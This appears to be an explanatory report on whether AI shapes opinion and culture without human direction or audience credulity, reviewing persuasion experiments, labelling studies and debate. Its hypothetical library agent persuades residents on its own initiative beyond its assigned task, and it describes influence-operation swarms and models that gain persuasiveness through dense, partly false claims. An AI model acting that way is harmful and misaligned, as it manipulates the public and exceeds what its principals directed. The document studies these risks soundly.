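# Can AI systems shape public opinion and culture without human direction or audience credulity?

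## What would count as AI shaping opinion without human direction or audience credulity?

Artificial intelligence (AI) reaches the public through several kinds of software. A language model is a statistical model of text. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers fit the model to an enormous amount of human writing until it can estimate which words are likely to come next, and refine it with ratings that tens of thousands of workers give to its outputs. A chatbot is a language model that people talk to. An agent is an AI system that takes actions such as posting, searching or writing to people over many steps, without a person approving each step. A recommender system decides which posts, videos or songs each user of a platform sees, often by predicting what will hold that user's attention. Any of these can serve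 in an influence operation, which is an organised attempt to sway a public while hiding who is behind it, but they also reach people in ordinary use.

Sceptics about AI influence can grant all this and still deny that the software itself matters much. On their account, when AI seems to have shifted public opinion, somebody wanted the public to think something and used AI to spread it faster and more cheaply, and the public was gullible enough to go along. In its strongest form, the position is that AI never influences the public unless a person directs it and the audience is credulous.

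A single sound counterexample would refute the claim that AI needs human direction to shape opinion, or the claim that it needs a credulous audience, but a case against one may not affect the other. If a campaign openly uses a chatbot to change the minds of careful, well-informed voters, that counts against the need for credulity but not the need for direction. An unplanned slant in a chatbot that sways people who believe everything it prints counts only against the need for direction. A weaker position holds that AI influence needs at least one of the two, and only a case with neither can refute it. Because a real effect may still be tiny, its size, how long it lasts and whether anyone has seen it outside a laboratory also matter.

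### Four degrees of human direction

Human direction here means a person's choice of what an AI system should make people think or do. It comes in degrees, and one invented case can illustrate them all. A town is about to vote on a small property tax to fund its library. Residents use a local chatbot for bus times, recipes and questions about the town. Over some months, support for the tax among its users rises to a few points above support among similar neighbours who don't use it.

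In the simplest case, the campaign for the tax writes a paragraph supporting it, or approves one that the model drafted, and the chatbot gives that paragraph to anyone who asks about the library. This is a *chosen message*. With a *chosen goal*, the campaign pays only for an instruction to win support for the tax. The system works out how to do that, and nobody has read the arguments it gives to a retired bus driver or a young landlord.

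In the next version, nobody has mentioned persuasion. The library's director has set up the chatbot as an agent and told it to close a gap in next year's budget. The agent finds in the council papers that the tax would close the gap, and starts arguing for it to residents who asked about something else. The director set a different task, and the system used influence on its *own initiative* to accomplish it. Finally, the shift may be a *side effect* that neither a person nor the system pursues. Perhaps the training text included more writing by people who love libraries than by people who resent property taxes. Or perhaps the chatbot tends to agree with its users, a habit known as sycophancy, and the residents who already leaned towards the tax, who were the larger group, became more confident in their view.

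Support rises by the same amount in all four versions, so a survey of residents cannot tell them apart. Telling them apart requires the instructions people gave the system and a record of what it did with them. Own initiative and side effect are the hardest pair to separate, because no person asked for influence in either. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) cites a test that helps separate them. A system aims at an outcome through an action if it had other actions available, can recognise the outcome when it happens, predicts that the action will lead to it, and stands to gain from it. The test does not require the system to reason as a human does. The library agent passes if its log shows that it compared the tax with other ways of closing the gap and predicted that talking to residents would help the vote. The accidentally slanted chatbot fails because nothing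 in it connects a favourable sentence about libraries with the result of a ballot.

Some cases fall between planned influence and side effects. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) separates incentives from intent and suggests finding incentives with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect a system's choices, the facts those choices affect, and the system's reward. If a path runs from the choices through a person's beliefs to the reward, the system has an incentive to change those beliefs, even if it has no plan to do so. Such paths are probably common, because many rewards depend on what people do next. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman give the example of recommender systems, which may have an incentive to make their users more predictable. Without evidence of planning, a case like that should be classed as a side effect.

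In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) examine the risk to African countries, with Mali and Ethiopia as cases. They rank AI-enabled influence on four levels of automation, which differ from these degrees. At the lowest level, people use models to write, translate or vary political messages. At the second, human operators still largely direct coordinated synthetic personas, which are sets of accounts with distinct invented identities. At the third, agents respond to engagement, change their messages or targets, and coordinate across accounts with less supervision. At the top level, the agents in a "goal-revising" swarm also alter their intermediate objectives and divide tasks among themselves.

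| Degree of direction | What a person chooses | What is left to the system | Nearest level on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen message | The wording, or its approval | Drafts, translations, variants | AI-assisted content; most synthetic personas |
| Chosen goal | The opinion to promote | Arguments, audiences, timing | Adaptive campaigns; goal-revising swarms |
| Own initiative | Some other task | Whether to use influence, and how | None |
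| Side effect | Training data, a ranking rule or an everyday use | No persuasive aim at all | None |

The lower half of the table has no match because Schroeder and colleagues define a swarm as agents that together pursue an influence objective. Someone may have handed nearly all the labour of a campaign to the agents and still have chosen its aim. A swarm that replaced the campaign's final aim would go beyond a chosen goal, but even the top of the ladder does not require this. Ten thousand adaptive accounts could therefore be both far more automated and far more directed than the library agent. Schroeder and colleagues similarly warn against confusing coordination with autonomy.

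They find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, consider swarms that revise their own goals speculative, and expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first. This supports the sceptics on deliberate campaigns, but it doesn't bear on side effects, which can occur without a campaign.

### Three kinds of credulity

"Credulity" also covers several different failings, as the residents of the town who came round to the tax show. One supports the tax because the chatbot argued for it and he has heard that AI can find the correct answer to political questions. This is *belief in hype*, the acceptance of exaggerated claims about what AI is or can do. A second resident read the chatbot's arguments in a neighbourhood forum, where someone had posted them under a name and photograph, and she thought they came from a person two streets away. This is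 a *mistaken source*, because she did not know that an AI system had produced the message. A third knew he was talking to a chatbot and doesn't think highly of chatbots, but he accepted its claim that the tax would cost an average household $40 a year and never asked where the figure came from. This is *uncritical acceptance*, taking a message's claims as true without weighing them.

It matters which one a sceptic means, because a remedy for one can be useless against another. A label reading "written by AI" would correct the woman's mistake, but it would do nothing about the $40 and might well strengthen the first man's conviction.

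A resident might know that she is talking to a chatbot and that chatbots make things up. She checks the $40 against the council's budget and finds it correct, raises the best objection she can think of, considers the reply, and changes her mind. If a campaign had told the chatbot to win people over, her case contradicts only the claim that AI influence requires credulity. If the chatbot's slant was an accident of training, her case also contradicts the claim that AI influence requires human direction, and the weaker claim that it requires at least one of the two.

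The fact that she was persuaded does not by itself show that she was credulous. If a sceptic treats persuasion as proof of credulity, no evidence could count against the sceptic's claim. This mistake is especially easy to make when credulity is defined as uncritical acceptance, since everybody takes most of what they hear on trust, from train timetables to dosage instructions. A fair test has to fix the signs of credulity before anyone looks at who was persuadable: whether people knew the source, what they believed about AI beforehand, whether they asked for reasons, and whether the claims were true. It should also measure how readily the same people accept the same claims from a leaflet or a human expert.

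Even then, the chatbot could give only the accurate points in favour of the tax and leave out those against it. Checking a stated fact is much easier than noticing a missing one, and it seems harsh to call a person credulous for overlooking what nobody showed her.

### Opinion and culture

So far the example has been about opinion, meaning attitudes to a policy, party or candidate and the votes that may follow. Opinion is easier to test than culture because researchers can randomly assign some people to talk to a chatbot and others to do something else, then compare the two groups. They usually measure the persuasive effect, which is the difference in average attitude between people who received a message and a comparison group, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. A shift on that scale is good evidence about attitudes just after the conversation, but weaker evidence about votes, because people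 may return to their earlier views before polling day or not vote at all.

Culture covers language, taste and shared stories, and it can change while opinion stays the same. Suppose the chatbot regularly calls the tax "the library pledge", and within a year the whole town does too, including the tax's opponents. This could happen without anyone changing their mind about the tax.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who signs his online notebook CRS (2025), writes that cultural content always passes between minds through some outward form, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. He describes a cultural technology as one that modifies this passage. Evidence that an AI system has changed culture must therefore trace content from the system into what people say, make and like when they are not using the system. A count of machine-made songs or articles measures only supply, and even a large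 supply may reach few people.

Comparison groups unaffected by the chatbot are also scarce, because residents who avoid it pick up "the library pledge" from neighbours who use it. That is how cultural influence would spread, but it also spoils the comparison between users and non-users. Researchers can instead check whether a phrase spread after a chatbot's release and faster than similar phrases that the chatbot does not favour. They can also look for homogenisation, the growing similarity of what different people write, make or think.

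### Harari, Farrell and colleagues, and Vinsel

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari rejects outright the claim that AI needs human direction to shape opinion, and his main concern is culture. In a 2023 essay for The Economist, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, he wrote that the danger lies in AI's command of language, whether in words, sounds or images. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* quotes his passage on QAnon, the American conspiracy movement. Harari wrote that, as far as anyone knew, humans had composed QAnon's messages and bots had only helped to spread them, but that future cults might revere texts that no human wrote.

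He has since put the point in terms of tools and agents. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Gardels for Noema magazine, he contrasted AI with the printing press, whose owners decide what to print, whereas an AI starts to make that decision itself. In a talk at Davos in January 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he predicted, "Soon most of the words in our minds will originate in a machine." He also retold the half-legendary story of a British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and Scots, and lost his country when the mercenaries acted on their own initiative.

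His evidence does not go that far. At Davos he asserted that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, but cited no experiment. In his interview with Gardels, he uses the example of social media, where companies set their ranking software to increase engagement and, by his account, promoting hatred and fear turned out to work best. "Nobody instructed the AIs to spread hatred and outrage," he says, and he treats this as an early example of what happens when an agent makes its own decisions. Of the four degrees, this is a side effect, because the companies wanted attention and the software had no plan to spread hatred. If his account is accurate, the case shows that software can push public feeling in a direction nobody chose, which is already a problem for the sceptic. The interview contains no measurements to show how far ranking damaged American democracy.

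Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Shalizi and James Evans think it is a mistake to see large models as agents. They compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know. A market price reduces a great deal of economic information to one usable number, losing most of the detail, and a large model does something similar to the text it learns from. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants. In *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi add that users have the illusion of dealing with the machine alone. They call it a "category error" to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

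Farrell and colleagues only partly agree with the sceptics. They say that thinking of large models as cultural technologies should raise our estimate of their possible impact, and their examples include influence that nobody directs. Central banks reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, which let the instabilities that led to the 2008 crisis build up. Farrell and colleagues deny that models act on their own initiative but leave open that they can have side effects nobody intended. This position is closer to Harari's than the difference in vocabulary suggests. Testing whether agents try to influence people without being asked will do more to settle the remaining dispute than further argument over the word "agent".

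Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech (Vice, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*), coined the term "criti-hype" for critical writing that feeds on a technology's hype and inflates it further (Umbau, *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*). The Umbau article applies the term to the reception of an open letter on the dangers of AI, and doubts the letter's warnings, except the one about disinformation. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea with what Cory Doctorow calls a "mind-control ray", the exaggerated claim, attractive to investors, that Meta's technology is astonishingly good at making people buy things. In later notes, summarised in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel objects that researchers who worry about harm keep choosing fashionable technologies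 that few people yet use.

The people who believe the hype here are those who write and read the warnings, and they may not be the people whose votes or tastes are at stake. Vinsel gives a good reason to distrust dramatic estimates of AI's power and to ask who profits from them. But he gives no reason to think AI has no influence, since people can exaggerate a real effect, as when an advertiser overstates the success of a campaign that did increase sales.

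### Whether building a system is directing it

One objection to the whole scheme of degrees is that human direction is never absent, because people build every AI system. They choose the training text, pay the raters, write the ranking rule and keep the servers running, so even the accidentally slanted library chatbot is the product of human choices. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper on chatbots, offers some support for this view. It says that one can impute an intention to an AI system from its designer's intention, the product's purpose, the user's intention, or the effects that somebody could have foreseen. But it concedes that intention becomes more complicated once a system acts autonomously from its designer.

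If "directed" means "built", however, the direction claim is only that AI influence requires an AI system that somebody built. That is true by definition, so no experiment or incident could count against it. It also leaves out the interesting part of the sceptical position, that behind every effective message is a person who wanted the public to hold that particular view. People built every grain market, but it does not follow that anyone chose the price of wheat. Similarly, an engineer who helped build an AI system but has never heard of the town did not choose its opinion of the library tax, even if the system influenced that opinion.

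The objection gets something right about responsibility. A maker can be at fault for a foreseeable effect it never wanted, as in negligence law. An effect can also become directed without any change to the software. If the chatbot's operator measures the slant and keeps it because it suits him, a side effect has become a chosen goal.

The degrees are more informative than a yes or no because an investigator has to look for different evidence in each case. If a person chose the message, there is an author to find, and if a person chose the goal, there is an instruction. The library agent's instructions contain only a harmless task about a budget, so the investigator has to read its log to learn what else it did. If the influence is a side effect, the instructions and the log may both show nothing wrong. The only trace is then a difference of a few points between residents who use the chatbot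 and residents who do not, and nobody will find it unless they think to measure it.

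## Can an AI system change people's minds in conversation?

The town's residents chose whether to use the library chatbot, so its users may have differed from their neighbours before they opened it. Experiments with random assignment avoid this problem. In the largest such experiments, text conversations of roughly 9 to 14 minutes moved political attitudes by about 9 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, though most of the shift disappeared within a year. Recent models moved attitudes further than champion debaters did.

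### How a persuasion experiment works

Each participant first rates a statement, such as "The town should raise the property tax to fund its library", from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). A computer then assigns people at random. One group talks to a chatbot with instructions to argue for the statement, and the other chats with a bot about something neutral. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Suppose eight residents take part:

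| Group | Ratings before | Average before | Ratings after | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chat | 30, 45, 50, 75 | 50 | 42, 55, 58, 81 | 59 |
| Neutral chat | 35, 40, 55, 70 | 50 | 37, 41, 57, 73 | 52 |

The first group's average rose by 9 points, but the persuasive effect is only 7 points, the difference between the two groups' final averages of 59 and 52. The neutral group's average rose by 2 points although nobody had argued with them, perhaps because people thought harder about the question the second time. Whatever caused that rise presumably affected the first group too, so the experimenter cannot credit 2 of its 9 points to the arguments. The neutral group also had a chat, so the comparison cancels out any effect of spending ten minutes with a friendly bot.

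Random assignment makes the groups alike only on average, so one group may start a point or two higher. Researchers therefore use a regression to estimate how much the persuasive chat adds for people who gave the same first rating. They also need far more than eight people, since in this example a single resident who moved 28 points for private reasons could produce the entire effect. They report a 95% confidence interval to show how much chance might matter. If they repeated the experiment many times, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect.

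Very different patterns can also produce the same average. An average effect of 7 points could mean that everyone moved by about 7 points, or that one person in ten moved by 70 and the rest didn't move.

### From conspiracy theories to 707 political issues

Conspiracy beliefs were a demanding early test of whether AI can change minds, because psychologists have long regarded them as nearly immune to evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier rebuttals had failed because they were too general. Believers often know more about their theory than the people arguing with them, and two believers in the same theory may rely on different evidence.

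The researchers asked Americans to describe in their own words a conspiracy theory they believed and what had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarized each description in one statement, and the participants rated how true it was. Those who rated it above the midpoint of the scale continued. About 60% of them had three rounds of conversation with the model, which used their stated reasons and followed an instruction to argue them out of the belief. The others discussed a neutral topic with it. All of them knew they were talking to an AI system.

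In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the persuasive group than in the neutral group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. Some ratings would probably have fallen anyway when people were asked again, because everyone had started above the midpoint, but the average in the neutral groups fell by only 1% and 3%.

Those figures come from the original article. Costello and colleagues later found that their analysis had not applied the screening rules as the article described them, and that a coding error had put extra rows into the public data. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan announced that the journal Science was evaluating a corrected analysis, which the researchers said matched the original in direction, statistical significance and size. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,044 believers with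 complete ratings, down from 2,190 in the original article. The reported fall in belief is still about 20%. Independent replication is more reassuring than the researchers' own reanalysis. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students have reproduced the result in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

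A later test used events so recent that little debunking material existed. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump or the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Talking with the chatbot about these beliefs lowered their confidence by around 7 points compared with a chat about cats and dogs. This was about half the effect on older theories, but five to seven times the effect of a fact sheet with 15 sourced items.

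Lin, Czarnek and colleagues applied the method to elections in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025). They randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential, 2025 Canadian federal or 2025 Polish presidential election. They also ran a fourth experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics. The conversations lasted three to five rounds. Science News reported in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the chats moved voters in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less, including Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump bot and Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris one. The effects were larger than researchers usually find for video adverts, even though participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature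 Asia, 2025).

Neither study could show much about what makes one system more persuasive than another. To investigate this, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and had 19 language models argue with them about 707 political issues. The average effect across conditions was 9.4 points. Conversation itself contributed to this. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

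Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. Training after the initial phase could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed were the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a separate model to predict how persuasive each reply would be, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 at every turn. This raised the effect of a small open model, which anyone with modest equipment can run, from about 6 points to 9.

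They also compared eight instructions on how to argue. Telling the model only to be as persuasive as it could shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised that to 10.6. Framing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences.

That led Hackenburg and colleagues to examine claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims made in a conversation, whether true or false. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. An automated checker, validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But for the more persuasive GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under the other instructions to 62% when the model was told to concentrate on facts and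 evidence. Telling another model to fabricate information added false claims without making it significantly more persuasive, so the errors seem more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

None of these experiments tested whether an AI system can persuade better than a capable, motivated person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, under conditions meant to help the human persuaders do their best. Their four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. As each participant arrived, software randomly matched them with an AI persuader, a human persuader who was then online, or a chatbot that made neutral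 conversation. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first three experiments, which covered ten UK policies, the researchers gave these models the facts-and-evidence instruction that had worked best in 2025.

The human persuaders included ordinary Prolific workers, as in earlier research. To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a three-week elimination tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. They also hired 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom had been world champions. The debaters voted on which policies they could argue best, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The last group were professional canvassers, who had each had a median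 of about 10,000 conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | Lead of the AI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from the coaching experiment alone, while the others come from three experiments pooled together. Skill clearly matters, since the tournament's best performers moved people 50% further than ordinary workers did. But the canvassers' long experience gave them no visible advantage over the ordinary workers.

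Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments, since a group average could hide an exceptional individual. The most persuasive, a coached debater, had an effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average in those experiments. The AI was more persuasive than the humans on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Of the people who initially disagreed with the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

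The fourth experiment measured donations, because participants give up nothing when they move a slider on a screen. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to one of 18 of the firm's canvassers, to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or to a chatbot about a neutral topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. For this task, the researchers told the model to explain what a single donation achieves, because earlier work had found that filling a conversation with facts about an issue did less to make people act.

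Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. The average gift among donors was also about 13 pence higher, so larger gifts from people who would have given anyway may account for much of the rest of the AI's advantage. That advantage therefore extends to persuading people to give away money, though it is easy to part with a pound received minutes earlier.

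### Why the AI did better

The obvious difference was the amount of text. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second.

Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to make the human debaters more persuasive. They invited 43 of them back and gave them a tool for practising against the AI that had beaten them. The tool showed how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have written in their place. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their effect on listeners rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily have been chance.

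The researchers then slowed the AI down. Software held back each reply for about 92 seconds, and the instructions asked for messages of about 51 words. Models obey length limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length each day:

*next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)*

Here *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned sample already collected. If the model had averaged 61 words halfway through, when it should have averaged 51, the formula would set the next target at (51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ 0.5, or 41 words. The model's actual final average was 55 words.

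At this pace the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The full-speed AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed one, although conversations with both lasted the same number of turns. Because the researchers assigned the two versions at random, this comparison is the strongest evidence that the AI's lead depends on how much it can write and how fast.

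The listeners' ratings help to explain why. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by roughly half as much, and they found the slowed AI more human. The main loss was therefore of information, as the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37.

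The same pattern appeared across all 13 groups of human and AI conversations in the first two experiments. The average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling counts the same) statistically accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted individual conversations for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

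A count of accurate claims accounted for only 75% of the variation in persuasion, less than a count of all claims did. If persuasion depended on accurate facts, the accurate count should have predicted it at least as well. Making more claims helped, and false claims seem to have persuaded about as well as true ones. This fits the 2025 result that instructing a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive.

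Still, claim density probably isn't the whole explanation. The slowed condition changed message length, delay and the number of claims together, so it cannot separate their effects. The coached debaters also tied with the slowed AI despite making fewer claims. Coaching added 1.6 claims to each of their conversations, a rise of 54%, which implies a total of fewer than five, while the slowed AI made about 12. The debaters were therefore more persuasive per claim, perhaps because they chose their claims better.

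It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the argument that a particular listener needs. Or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims in it. The last explanation would be uncritical acceptance, but Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between the three.

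### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants back. In the attitude experiments, 2,782 people rated the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead over the humans had shrunk to 1.5 points.

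Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their first, and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on that decision.

The remaining effect of 1.9 points, about 14% of the original, is small, but it is unusual for one chat with a stranger to have any effect after most of a year. The researchers argue that lasting effects are hard to explain as participants giving the answers they thought were wanted. That argument applies only to the part that lasted, so some of the 11 points that disappeared may have reflected politeness or a passing impression rather than a change of mind.

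Earlier studies followed people for shorter periods. In the 2025 UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect they measured remained after more than a month. Together with the 2026 follow-up, these results suggest that the effect shrinks quickly at first and a small part of it lasts, although the studies used different models and topics. Conspiracy beliefs are the exception. In the original analysis of their first experiment, Costello and colleagues detected no significant rebound after ten days or two months. This may be because people rarely hear the case for a conspiracy theory again once they have given it up, while arguments about housing or tax are often in the news. Nobody has yet published the ten-month follow-up of the conspiracy conversations needed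 for a fair comparison.

### What the experiments leave open

The participants in the UK experiments were paid and had agreed to take part, and in 2026 many came back for several sessions. The AI's lead was also present in their first session, but people who would never sign up for such a conversation may respond differently. A campaign would also have to hold their attention, and few people may spend 14 minutes arguing about politics with an AI outside a paid survey.

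The setting favoured the AI in some respects. The conversations took place in text, where writing quickly is a large advantage. To stop people from pasting in AI-written replies, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had answered. A real campaign worker could paste in prepared paragraphs, which might reduce the AI's advantage. Canvassers might also do better face to face or by telephone, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

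All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. A message from a friend or doctor draws on trust that neither a debater nor a chatbot could build in 15 minutes. The experiments also did not include salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

Finally, people chose what the AI should argue in every experiment, so the results are consistent with the view that AI needs human direction to shape opinion. But they also show that a little direction is enough. In 2025, an AI told only which position to defend and to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 points for the best instruction.

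## Does AI persuasion work only on people who are deceived, uncritical or taken in by claims about AI?

Participants in the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders were not told which kind they were talking to, so the result does not show how well AI persuades people who know it is AI. Experiments that reveal the source suggest that AI still persuades them, although in one recent study of COVID-19 beliefs, a supposedly human partner changed participants' beliefs nearly twice as much. There is less evidence on whether persuasion depends on believing hype about AI. The role of uncritical acceptance is the hardest of the three to judge, because people in these conversations do miss false claims, and it is debatable whether that makes them gullible.

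### Telling people who wrote the message

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read a message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message. The researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

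Support rose by 9.7 points on average. The rise was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human one (confidence interval −2.9 to 0.8). Most readers believed the label they saw (95% for the AI label and 89% for the human one). When Gallegos and colleagues excluded those who didn't, the gap between the two labels widened to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. Labelling a message as a human expert's may therefore raise support by a point or two more than labelling it as AI-written, and older readers in particular seemed to respond less favourably to the AI label. But most labelling proposals would leave human writing unlabelled, and the difference in support between the AI label and no label was almost zero, too small for the experiment to detect.

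The label revealed that the model was an AI but also called it an expert, which may have raised its standing. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested a conversation instead of a single message. GPT-4o argued against a belief held by each of 955 people, and the researchers described it to some as an AI and to others as an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in other poorly supported claims by about 5, with no significant difference between the two descriptions. Telling the model to write more like a human made no significant difference either.

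People who were told they were talking to an expert could still have suspected an AI. In comments afterwards, 45% of them clearly took their partner for a person, while 21% suspected an AI. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much their beliefs changed. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5% against 42.7%), but the result held when Boissin and colleagues assumed that no dropout had changed their beliefs.

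Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got a different result. British and American participants with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine debated a conspiracy belief with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers told some of them that the chatbot was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, and added artificial delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make this believable. Confidence in the belief fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person. The researchers had predicted the reverse because they expected people to find it easier to concede to a machine.

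The true gap may be smaller. The analysis covered 554 people and excluded 87 who doubted that their partner was human. Ballot and colleagues admit that this may have left the more gullible participants in the group told they were debating a person. If those 87 had not changed their views at all, the average fall for everyone told this would have been about 9 points. The people who knew they were debating an AI also read messages deliberately written to sound human, which were less polite than a chatbot's usual messages and may have put them off. Still, the researchers could be right that people are warier of AI on matters of health, or that attitudes to chatbots have become more negative since the earlier experiments.

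Being mistaken about the source can therefore make people easier for an AI to persuade, at least on some subjects, and this gives a campaign a reason to hide its use of a chatbot. But AI can persuade people without that mistake. In all three studies, the views of people who knew the words came from an AI still shifted by roughly 5 to 10 points.

### Why trust and persuasion can come apart

Other experiments have found that labels do make people more sceptical. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In one, Americans saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts and rated either the headlines' accuracy or their own willingness to share them. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered the ratings by 2.7 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false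 and whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. Labelling a headline as false lowered them by 9.3 points.

In the other experiment, some participants read an explanation of the label. The label lowered ratings when participants read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, or when they read no explanation, but not when they read that AI had only improved the style or written a first draft. People seem to assume that "AI-generated" means nobody supervised the result.

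Someone who reads only a headline that the library tax would cost $40 a year has little to judge the claim by except its source, so an AI label matters to her. If the message instead gives the library's shortfall as $360,000 and the number of households as 9,000, she can work out the $40 herself. She still has to trust the two figures, but part of the case no longer depends on the author's reputation. Gallegos and colleagues similarly suggest that factual and logical messages are credible from almost any source. They expect a larger penalty for the AI label if models start to write more personal, human-sounding appeals.

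People can also think less of a source and still be willing to take its advice. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent, but rated the advice just as highly and were equally willing to use it. The same survey of the field cites an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be less persuasive than identical arguments attributed to a human. However, how persuasive people judge an argument to be may not match how much it changes their own views.

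### Does it matter how highly people think of AI?

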